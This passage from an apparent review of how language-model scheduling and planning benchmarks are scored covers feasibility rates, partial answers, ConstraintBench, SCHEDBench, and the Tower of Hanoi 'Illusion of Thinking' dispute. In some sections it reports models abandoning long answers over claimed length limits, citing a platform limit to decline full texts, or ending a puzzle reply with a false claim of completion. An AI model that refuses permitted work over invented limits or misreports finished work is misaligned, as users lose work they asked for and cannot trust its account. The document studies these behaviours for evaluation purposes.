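Evaluators have to decide how to count unreadable replies in the feasibility rate. The strict choice is to count them as infeasible and divide by all instances. Tso and colleagues do this so that a model gains nothing by failing to produce a readable answer. This rate suits someone who needs a schedule, for whom a description and an overlapping schedule are equally useless. But readers can't tell the two failures apart unless the evaluator also publishes the count of unreadable replies.

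Dropping unreadable replies from the denominator measures how good a model's answers are when it gives one, which can change a ranking. In GraphArena, Qwen2.5-72B has a feasible answer for 21.4% of the large NP-complete problems, the lowest share of the ten models. Among its readable answers, the share is 21.4 / 63.5, or about 34%, which puts it seventh, ahead of Llama 3 8B, Gemma-7B and Mixtral. A smaller change occurs with 2026 models in ConstraintBench, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a feasibility rate of 49.0% over 200 problems, fifth of six models. Thirteen of its replies were errors, mostly because it reached its text limit before answering. Without them, the rate is 98 / 187, or 52.4%, and the model ranks third.

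Partial credit can make the classes harder or easier to tell apart, depending on what earns it. The three-job instance has 15 pairwise rules. Each of the three jobs has two order rules, and each of the three machines has three pairs of operations that must not overlap. If credit is given for each rule kept, the infeasible schedule, which breaks one, scores 93%, close to the optimal schedule's 100%. The partial answer breaks no rule, so its score depends on whether the program counts an absent operation as a violation. If credit is given for each operation that matches a feasible schedule, the descriptive response gets 0 out of 9 and the partial answer gets 3 out of 9.

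Strict scoring can be justified because a factory can't run two jobs on one machine at the same time, however good the rest of the plan is. But a person could repair the infeasible schedule by delaying one operation for 55 minutes, while a description contains no schedule to repair. Evaluators who want to know why models fail need to record that difference, which is lost in a pass-or-fail score.

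Averaging the optimality gap over only the feasible answers favors an unreliable model more than any other scoring choice. Graders have a good reason to do it, since an infeasible or missing answer has no meaningful gap. But suppose two models receive the same ten job-shop instances. Model A gives one feasible schedule, 2% above the optimum, and describes a method the other nine times. Model B also gets within 2% on that instance, and solves the other nine with a gap of 20% each. Model A's average gap is then 2% and Model B's is about 18%, although Model B solved all ten instances and Model A solved one.

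| | Feasible answers | Average gap, feasible only | Average gap, serial schedule for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 10 | 2% | 120.8% |
| Model B | 10 of 10 | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Model A looks nine times better than Model B on the feasible-only average, although it did not beat Model B on any instance. The last column replaces each failure with a schedule that runs the jobs one after another, with an assumed gap of 134%, the value for the three-job instance. This substitution works for a job shop but not for timetabling, which has no such easy fallback. Comparing only the instances that both models solved works for either problem, but here there is only one such instance.

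Published results contain a case almost as extreme. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* reports a median gap of 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for GPT-5.5 when the models write schedules directly. GPT-5.4's median comes from one feasible schedule in 300 attempts, while GPT-5.5's comes from 171. Ranking the models by gap alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. The paper prints the feasibility rates beside the gaps and warns that the medians may cover different instances.

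### Counting descriptive responses separately

None of these schemes has a class for descriptive responses. Adding one would mean sorting the missing answers again, which a program can partly do. It can detect empty replies, and for cut-off replies, the service that runs the model usually returns a code showing whether the model stopped by itself or hit the length limit. Tso and colleagues identified their cut-off replies this way. The evaluator should check for cut-offs early, because a reply that explains its approach and runs out of space before the schedule looks descriptive, but the model might have continued with a solution.

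A more tolerant parser, or a person, can then look for complete solutions in unexpected layouts and return them to the constraint check. A person has to classify the remaining replies using a written definition that settles the borderline cases in advance: a reply with two start times and a page of explanation, a reply that contains a program instead of a schedule, and a reply that claims no schedule exists. That person should also check a sample of the infeasible answers, in case the parser extracted an illustration instead of a solution.

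One reader's labels are not enough, because someone else may draw the line differently. Usually, two people label the same replies independently and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label dominates. Suppose two readers sort 100 missing answers into "descriptive" and "other". Both label 80 answers "descriptive" and 8 "other", and they disagree on the remaining 12, with each reader choosing "descriptive" for six of them. They agree on 88%, but each used "descriptive" 86 times, so chance alone would make them agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.5 would be a reason to tighten the definition of "descriptive" before publishing a count.

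Checking how many of GraphArena's missing answers describe a method would take little work. Tang and colleagues recorded every response and planned to release them. About 1,100 of Qwen2.5-72B's 3,000 replies to the large NP-complete problems were counted as missing. A random sample of 100 of those would be enough to estimate the share that describe a method, to within about ten percentage points.

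## What recent benchmarks find

Three scheduling benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models than GraphArena did, and the two that count missing answers find hardly any. Feasibility rates vary much more between benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible schedules for 16 of the 20 job-shop problems in ConstraintBench and for none of the 262 in SCHEDBench. Since the model and the type of problem are the same, the difference must come from the instances, the settings or the prompt.

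### Half-finished schedules in NL ⇒ Schedule

Liao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *NL ⇒ Schedule*, gave nine models written descriptions of workplaces and asked for schedules. They assembled 135 jobs from manufacturing, construction, pharmaceuticals and cooking, drawing on engineering handbooks, company websites and video games. They combined jobs that compete for the same machines into 240 instances, 40 of each size from five to ten jobs, and used sentence templates and GPT-4 to turn the data into prose. The problem is close to a job shop, except that a job may have operations that can run in either order.

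The benchmark has three rates, and the first two give credit for incomplete work:

- *Steps executed* is the share of a job's operations that the schedule carries out correctly, averaged over the jobs in an instance and then over all instances.
- *Tasks completed* is the share of jobs in which every operation is correct, averaged over all instances.
- *Schedules feasible* is the feasibility rate.

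If an instance has n jobs, and the schedule gets Cᵢ of job i's Oᵢ operations right, the first rate is (1/n) Σ Cᵢ/Oᵢ. The second is the share of jobs with every operation right (Cᵢ = Oᵢ). If the checker counts only the later of two overlapping operations as wrong, four of the invented responses to the three-job instance would score as follows.

| Response | Steps executed | Tasks completed | Feasible |
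|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 0% | 0% | no |
| Partial, three operations | 33% | 0% | no |
| Complete, with an overlap | 89% | 67% | no |
| Complete but slow | 100% | 100% | yes |

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Here are five of them, in percent:

| Model | Steps, 5 jobs | Tasks, 5 jobs | Feasible, 5 jobs | Steps, 10 jobs | Tasks, 10 jobs | Feasible, 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
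| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 60.1 | 42.5 | 17.5 |
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 51.5 | 38.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2 | 45.5 | 25.0 | 52.8 | 34.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.2 | 31.5 | 5.0 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 27.9 | 19.5 | 0 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 0 |

On ten-job instances, Gemini 2.5 Pro executed 60% of the steps but produced only 7 feasible schedules out of 40. A feasible schedule counts as 100% for both steps executed and jobs completed, so the 33 failures averaged about 52% of steps right and 30% of jobs complete. A typical failed answer was therefore a real attempt at a schedule, with half of it usable.

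An operation may not count as executed because it is missing, on the wrong machine, too short or in conflict with another. Liao and colleagues sorted these errors for each model. Qwen3 left out whole jobs in 78.7% of its schedules. Gemini 2.5 Pro included exactly the right jobs in 87.9% of its schedules, but often skipped operations within them or assigned the wrong machine. Abgaryan and colleagues had mentioned partial answers in passing in 2024, and these were the normal result for at least one large model of 2025. Some of Qwen3's schedules may have contained no jobs at all, because the paper gives no rule for replies without a readable schedule. A reply that only described how to solve the problem would probably have been counted as an omission.

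Search was probably not the main obstacle. When the models produced feasible schedules, the makespans were about as good as those of the best dispatching rule. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the descriptions for OR-Tools, which did the scheduling, but at most 40% of the five-job schedules were feasible. Faulty code caused some of those failures, but misreading the description would limit any model, with or without a solver. GPT-4 may also have blurred a few details when rewriting the texts, although automatic checks found few omissions.

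### ConstraintBench: a form to fill in

Tso and colleagues wrote 20 problems in each of ten domains and presented each one as a business scenario. They required structured output, where the service running the model forces the reply into a fixed layout of named fields. If a program still couldn't read the reply, they retried up to three times. The OpenAI and Anthropic models could use up to 64,000 tokens, including up to 55,000 for reasoning before they answered. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran with its default reasoning.

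The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the 200 problems. Averages over the six models vary enormously by domain:

| Domain | Average feasibility |
|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% |
| Job shop | 76.7% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% |
| Project planning | 8.3% |
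| Crew assignment | 0.8% |

Of the 1,200 replies, 22 (1.8%) counted as errors, ranging from 0 to 13 per model. In 18 of them, the model used up its tokens on reasoning without reaching an answer. The other four were lost connections and replies that stayed unreadable after the retries, so at most four replies could have been descriptions that the grader recorded as errors.

The count shows that these models, given a form for start times, nearly always fill it in. Like the results from the output-only prompt in *SCHEDBench*, it doesn't measure how often the same models would give a description in an ordinary chat, because the form has no field for a description. A model with no schedule to offer could return an empty list, which the checker would record as an infeasible answer.

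The models schedule job shops rather well. GPT-5.2-pro solved 19 of 20 problems, and the weakest model, o4-mini, solved 12. Of the 92 feasible schedules from all six models, 41 were within 0.1% of the optimum, and the median gap was 1.3%. A model could not get close to these results by running the jobs one after another.

Some of the very low domain averages may have little to do with planning ability. In project planning, the dominant error in all six models was giving tasks too few periods. Tso and colleagues attribute this to a systematic misreading of how durations work, but an ambiguous convention could produce the same pattern. A task that starts in period 3 and finishes in period 5 lasts three periods if both ends count and two if they don't. If the prompt doesn't specify how to count, six capable models could all use a different rule from the checker's. Similarly, the most common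 error in bin packing is a reference to a bin that doesn't exist, such as "b2-1", which looks like a name for the first copy of bin b2.

Crew assignment is harder to explain this way because its errors are more varied. Only one of 120 crew assignment answers was feasible. Without crew assignment and project planning, GPT-5.2-pro's overall rate would be 80.6%.

### SCHEDBench: only the schedule

*SCHEDBench* is much larger, with 1,132 instances from standard research libraries. It has 262 job shops, 149 nurse rosters and 21 university timetables. The other 700 are project-scheduling problems, in which activities share limited pools of workers or equipment and some can't start until others have finished. In the multi-mode version, each activity can be done in several ways, with different durations and costs.

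The system prompt requires the model to begin its response with the first line of the schedule and to write no reasoning. The thirteen models almost always complied. Only 56 of 14,716 replies (0.4%) were unreadable, with no more than 18 from any one model. The unreadable replies stay in the denominator and count as infeasible.

The feasibility rates, in percent, for five of the models:

| Model | Job shop | Single-mode projects | Multi-mode projects | Nurse rosters | Timetables | All |
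|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1 | 22.0 | 56.7 | 78.5 | 4.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5 | 12.8 | 49.7 | 73.2 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.8 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 61.7 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 32.2 | 0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 26.2 | 0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.5 made feasible schedules for 257 of the 262 job shops. Seven of the thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made none.

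The benchmark labels job shops easy, medium or hard based on how hard it is for solvers to find the best schedule and prove it is the best. The labels don't predict feasibility, because running the jobs one after another is always feasible. GPT-5.5 solved all 80 hard job shops and 96.4% of the easy ones, and Qwen3.5-27B also did better on the hard ones (52.5%) than on the easy ones (42.4%).

The most likely explanation for the zeros is that the seven models lost track of which machines were busy while writing down start times, with little or no working beforehand. The zeros can't be failures of search, since a serial schedule needs none. Formatting wasn't the problem either, because nearly all the job-shop replies were readable, and the same models produced feasible rosters for 91% to 100% of the easy problems from a nurse-rostering competition. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 wrote programs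 that produced feasible schedules for all 100 job shops in a subset, so it had no general difficulty understanding the problems.

*SCHEDBench* uses a program to compute each reply's coverage, the share of the required assignments that the model made. These figures could have shown how many answers were partial, but the published tables list only how much coverage changes when the problem is reworded.

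### How good GPT-5.5's job-shop schedules are

A rate of 98% would be less impressive if GPT-5.5 had run the jobs one after another. In the benchmark's printed example, which has ten jobs and five machines, the operations add up to 2,507 hours and the best known makespan is 590. A serial schedule would therefore have a gap of (2,507 − 590) / 590, or 325%. The maximum gap grows with the number of machines. With m machines, no schedule can finish in less than 1/m of the total work, so the serial gap can reach (m − 1) × 100%, or 900% for ten machines.

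Qwen3.5-27B seems to have done something like this. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, by the same two researchers, breaks down the model's results on a subset of 100 job shops and 200 project problems. On the 52 job shops it solved, the median gap was 697%, so its makespans were typically about eight times the best known value, roughly what serial schedules would give on shops with ten or more machines.

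GPT-5.5's gaps are not available by problem type, but its overall median gap for this subset was 36.7%. The model made 171 feasible schedules, 98 for job shops and 73 for projects. At least 86 of them had a gap of 36.7% or less, and no more than 73 of those can be project schedules, so at least 13 are job-shop schedules. Serial job-shop schedules would have gaps in the hundreds of percent, so these 13 must run several jobs in parallel. The other 85 job-shop schedules could be anything from slightly better than serial to very good.

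On 470 plainly worded instances, GPT-5.5 produced 395 feasible schedules, with a median gap of 4.3% and a mean gap of 747%. *SCHEDBench* attributes the high mean to a few extreme cases among mostly near-optimal schedules. But if only 20 schedules were extreme, they would need an average gap of almost 15,000% to produce that mean, so a larger number of very poor schedules seems more likely. These could include serial job-shop schedules. They could also include nurse rosters, since models that solved little besides rosters have mean gaps above 1,000%.

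GPT-5.5's result is good evidence that it can keep track of a large job shop without breaking the rules, but weaker evidence that it can schedule one efficiently. Publishing the gap for each instance beside its serial makespan would show how efficient the schedules are.

### The same problems in other words

The 470 instances come in five versions. The plain version uses standard names and a fixed order. One version shuffles the constraints, another replaces the standard names with ones from a theme such as film production, and another paraphrases the sentences. The last version makes all three changes. All five versions keep the same numbers and rules, so they have the same feasible schedules.

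With all three changes, average feasibility fell from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5 fell from 84.0% to 61.5%, and nearly all of its loss came from the project problems:

| GPT-5.5, feasible | Plain | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 98% | 98% |
| Multi-mode projects | 89% | 53% |
| Single-mode projects | 82% | 20% |

*SCHEDBench* compares violation rates, the number of broken constraints per assignment, to find out which change mattered. These rates might also vary with the random choices used to make each change, so the study measures this noise using three random versions of 150 instances. Shuffling the constraints had an effect clearly above the noise in five models, including GPT-5.4 and both Llama models. Paraphrasing had such an effect only in Llama 4 Maverick, and themes had no such effect in any model.

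GPT-5.5, the strongest model, lost 106 feasible schedules, yet its median change on this measure was zero. The median stays at zero when fewer than half of the instances change, so it misses this large effect.

Shuffling alone left GPT-5.5's violation rate unchanged in at least three quarters of the instances, but paraphrasing alone changed it in at least a quarter. Paraphrases may do more harm in project scheduling than in job shops because the order of a project's activities is spread over many sentences, some of which name the later activity first. Misreading one of them can make the whole schedule infeasible. In a job shop, each job's operations appear together and in order. A model that fails on a paraphrased project has not necessarily reached the limit of its planning ability, since GPT-5.5 solved four times as many of the same single-mode problems when they were worded plainly.

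### Plans in a formal language

The most favourable results come from the neighbouring field of automated planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that gets from a starting situation to a goal, such as loading, driving and unloading trucks until every package has arrived. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with classical planners, which are conventional programs built for this task. The figures here are from the paper's May 2026 revision.

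The benchmark has 45 new problems in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest involve stacking 477 blocks or delivering 470 lift passengers. The models read each problem in a formal planning language, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt, no tools, and the provider's default limit on output. Any valid plan counted, however long. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

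| System | Solved, of 360 | With meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

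Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the classical planners comes from two domains with repetitive plans, one about making sandwiches and the other about collecting spanners. It solved 89 problems there, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu was ahead by 181 to 156. In the blocks domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. Like running jobs one after another, this requires no search and produces a valid but long plan. The model must still get every step right, and several of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

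The scoring counts invalid plans, cut-off replies and descriptions all as unsolved, so the study doesn't show which of these occurred in the 115 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. It does show that language models can do more than talk about plans. GPT-3.5 failed every problem, but within a few years a model with no tools was solving about as many as the best dedicated planners.

### Why the studies disagree

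Several models appear in two of these studies, which makes the disagreements easier to examine.

| Model | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 262 job shops, *SCHEDBench* | 16 of 20 job shops, Tso and colleagues |
| o4-mini | 55 of 240 schedules, Liao and colleagues | 12 of 20 job shops, Tso and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 of 240 schedules, Liao and colleagues | 161 of 360 plans, Corrêa and colleagues |
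| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 of 240 schedules, Liao and colleagues | 157 of 360 plans, Corrêa and colleagues |

A difference in reasoning effort best explains the Opus result. In ConstraintBench, the model could work through the schedule for tens of thousands of tokens before filling in the form. *SCHEDBench* used each provider's default settings, which might not include reasoning before the answer, and its prompt tells models not to show their work. A model that doesn't reason before answering therefore has to get each start time right as it writes it.

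The results for OpenAI's models also fit this explanation. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the job shops in ConstraintBench. In *SCHEDBench*, its successor GPT-5.4 solved none of the 262 job shops, and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of them. A change in the default amount of reasoning could easily produce this pattern, while it would be strange for an ability to vanish in one version and return in the next. *SCHEDBench* doesn't report how much each model reasoned, so this is an inference. Running GPT-5.4 on the same job shops with high reasoning effort would test it.

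Instance size probably contributes as well. ConstraintBench includes only problems that Gurobi could solve to proven optimality within a time limit, which keeps them manageable, while the job shops in *SCHEDBench* go up to 100 jobs on 100 machines. In project scheduling, GPT-5.5's feasibility rate falls from 57% with 30 activities to 23% with 60 and 4% with 90 or more. But size alone can't explain Claude Opus 4.6's zero on the job shops, since they start at six jobs and six machines.

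The results of Liao and colleagues are low for a different reason, which is that the models have to extract the machines, durations and order from prose. The instances have only five to ten jobs, and three of the nine models were strong reasoning models. Corrêa and colleagues use a formal planning language, which removes the extraction step. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so the last two rows of the table can't show how much of the gap is due to reading.

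Overall scores depend heavily on the mix of problem types. GPT-5.5's 55.9% combines 98% on job shops with 22% on single-mode projects, so the same model would have scored much lower on a benchmark with more projects. Anyone citing a feasibility rate should therefore name the problem type and reasoning setting along with the model.

The first reports of descriptive responses involved job shops, where the best results are now 95% for GPT-5.2-pro and 98% for GPT-5.5. The newest model in these four studies is from April 2026, so the figures may understate what models can do at the end of the year.

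Language models can produce schedules that are much better than merely feasible when they are free to run code. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (November 2026) describes an agent, a language model that works through a long task by running commands and reading the results. The agent used open-source tools and programs it wrote itself, without a commercial solver. The programs it wrote found better schedules than any previously known for three established families of problems, including very large job shops.

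## Long answers that models cut short

A model may also stop writing before it finishes a solution. In June 2025, researchers argued publicly over whether this had happened in a study of puzzles whose solutions run to hundreds or thousands of moves. The dispute is the best-documented case in which graders may have mistaken a shortened answer for an inability to solve the problem. The models in the study are now out of date, but later experiments, some from 2026, help distinguish stopping early from making mistakes.

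### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Most of the argument concerns Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, stacked by size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

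Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 disks must go to the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again to the third. The smallest number of moves, M(N), is therefore 2M(N − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. The player can work out every move by the same reasoning, so the puzzle requires no search. Adding disks only makes the solution longer, from 31 moves for five disks to 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

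The other puzzles have shorter solutions. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers on a line swap sides in (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply. A program replayed each list of moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. Their reasoning then got shorter, although most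 of the token budget was still unused. OpenAI's o3-mini shortened its reasoning the most.

Shojaee and colleagues also added a solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. They concluded that the models are poor at carrying out exact steps, even when the steps are given.

That conclusion is stronger for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends, so the model still has to search. The test also can't rule out brevity as a cause, because a model that stops when a list gets too long would stop just as early when given the algorithm.

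### Lawsen's reply

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the study's results reflected its design. A Twitter user had repeated the Hanoi test and posted a reply in which the model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that requires every move would fail this reply, just as it would fail a list full of illegal moves. Lawsen does not report how often models wrote such sentences.

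The objection about River Crossing is that the original study included unsolvable instances and counted them as failures. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those instances. They point out that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Like running jobs one after another, this takes no search.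 The solution still has 197 crossings, so a long answer alone didn't make the model fail.

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer by asking for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 succeeded with "very high accuracy" and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says the budget didn't allow enough trials for a firm statistical result.

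This test is no harder with 15 disks than with three, because a standard Hanoi program takes the number of disks as an input. That program is also a common exercise in programming courses, so a model may reproduce it from memory. The result is good evidence that these models could state the method precisely enough for a computer to run it, but much weaker evidence that they could have written out all the moves correctly themselves.

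### Did the answers fit?

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a full list needs about 10(2ᴺ − 1) tokens. The table compares this with output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of 64,000 | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 10% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 82% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% | 328% |

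The largest puzzle whose solution fits has 12 disks under the lower limit and 13 under the higher one, so no model could have listed the moves for 15 disks, regardless of its ability to solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the results for more than 12 disks. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up at most 4% of the lower limit.

Reasoning also uses tokens, and the prompt required models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. 64,000 tokens can hold 25 complete lists at eight disks, six at ten disks, and only one at twelve, where a draft and a final answer would not both fit. The limit could therefore have caused failures at twelve disks, but it could hardly have caused them at eight.

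In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen got a different result by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after every move. An answer would then take about 5 × 4ᴺ tokens, or 81,920 for seven disks, which would explain the collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't write this way, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. In the current version, Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before the limits and argues instead that they stop because they misjudge how much room they have. Calculating the length of an answer can't test this new claim, which is about a habit of stopping early rather than a limit on length.

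### Stopping early or going wrong

A model that stops early lists only legal moves, while one that loses track of the disks lists an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues recorded where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks it typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023. A preference for short answers doesn't explain an illegal move so early in the list.

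These figures describe only the replies that contained a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues also discarded replies that lacked the requested format, including the list of moves, and they don't say how many. A reply that only described a method would therefore have been excluded rather than counted as a failure, while a readable list that stopped halfway would probably have counted as a failure. The number of usable replies is also uncertain, because the paper specifies 25 samples for each puzzle size, which would make every accuracy a multiple of 4%, but reports 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 with eight disks.

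A short list may be a mistake rather than a deliberate abbreviation. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a reply from Qwen3-4B, a small model, to a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. The first illegal move is number 23, and the reply ends at move 63 with the false claim that all the disks are on the last peg. It doesn't mention running out of space. Six disks need exactly 63 moves, so the model may have been reproducing the length of a smaller solution.

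*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to establishing how often models give up. The researchers gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models check the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity. They then separated failures where the model made such a statement and abandoned the task from failures where it attempted a solution and got it wrong.

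| Model | Gave up over length | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely gave up more often than the others, and did so almost every time on the hardest problems. Lawsen was therefore right that these models often stop because of the answer's length, and that a grader that scores only the final list can't detect this. But the percentages combine all puzzle sizes, and the models gave up more often as the puzzles grew, so the percentages don't show how much of the collapse at seven or eight disks came from stopping.

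They also don't show that a model which gave up would have succeeded if it had continued. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could call a 12-disk puzzle too long and also be unable to solve it, which is likely given its early errors in the Apple study. Conversely, a model that stopped without giving a reason would count as having tried and failed.

Igbinedion and colleagues trace the habit to poor estimates of length. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had needed. Models that had expressed concern about length overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by about 19%. Because the question came after the answer, the overestimate could be a result of the difficulty rather than the reason for stopping. Further training on successful solutions that expressed no such concern reduced the habit by more than half.

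Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ a lot for two models that the same company released in 2025. Finding that one model cuts answers short because of their length is therefore only weak evidence about its successor.

### Asking for fewer moves at a time

If length is the obstacle, a model should do better when each reply only has to contain a few moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, running ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without progressing.

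Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found a similar pattern with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models. With a limit of 30,000 tokens and at most eight disks, no answer was cut off, but success still collapsed. They then connected two of the models to a program that tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and accepted one move at a time. Success collapsed with fewer disks than before, and the models often went in loops. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact number of disks at which success collapses is uncertain.

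Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the optimal strategy in the prompt and asked for one move per request, showing the model only the current position. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step.

The strategy probably explains much of the difference. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used essentially the original prompts, which give the rules but not the method. Without a method, a model given only a half-finished puzzle has to work out how to continue, which can be harder than continuing its own list of moves. Su and colleagues showed the model every earlier move, so its mistakes and loops remained in its input.

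Pushkin and Abbé also found errors that length can't explain. In Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got some steps wrong more than half the time, even though each reply needed only one move and the resulting position. The model ran at low reasoning effort, so this isn't the best it could do. But these were failures of execution, because the prompt gave the correct strategy and there was no long answer to avoid.

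Newer models still have trouble with long chains of steps when they can't run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort on artificial logic circuits. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems at a depth of 15, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. At depths of 127 and 255, the accuracy of both models collapsed. Every request completed, so failed requests didn't cause the collapse, but the models could still have given up within a completed reply.

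Together, the experiments support neither side's strongest claim. Some models did abandon long lists they had room to write, so a score of zero did not always mean the model had tried and failed. But in the two 2025 studies the collapse persisted when models were asked to write less, and GPT-5.2 made errors even when it had to write only one move.

### Refusing to write at length

In puzzles, it is hard to tell stopping early from failing because every extra move is another chance to make a mistake. Ordinary prose has no single correct sequence, so a refusal to write at length is easier to recognise. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for answers, summaries, arguments and creative texts of 16 to 8,192 English words or Chinese characters.

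They distinguish two ways of declining. In a *direct refusal*, the model writes that the text would be too long and produces little or none of it. In a *refusal with attempt*, the model gives the same reason but provides a summary, an outline or an opening section. The second type is most like a descriptive or partial answer to a scheduling problem. In one example, the model writes that a platform limit prevents the full text, then offers a detailed framework and a few sample chapters.

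The rates depend strongly on the length requested:

| Requested length | Refusals of either type |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 words | negligible |
| 2,048 words | a few, all with an attempt |
| 4,096 words | under 5% for most models |
| 8,192 words | over 10% on average, nearly 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini |

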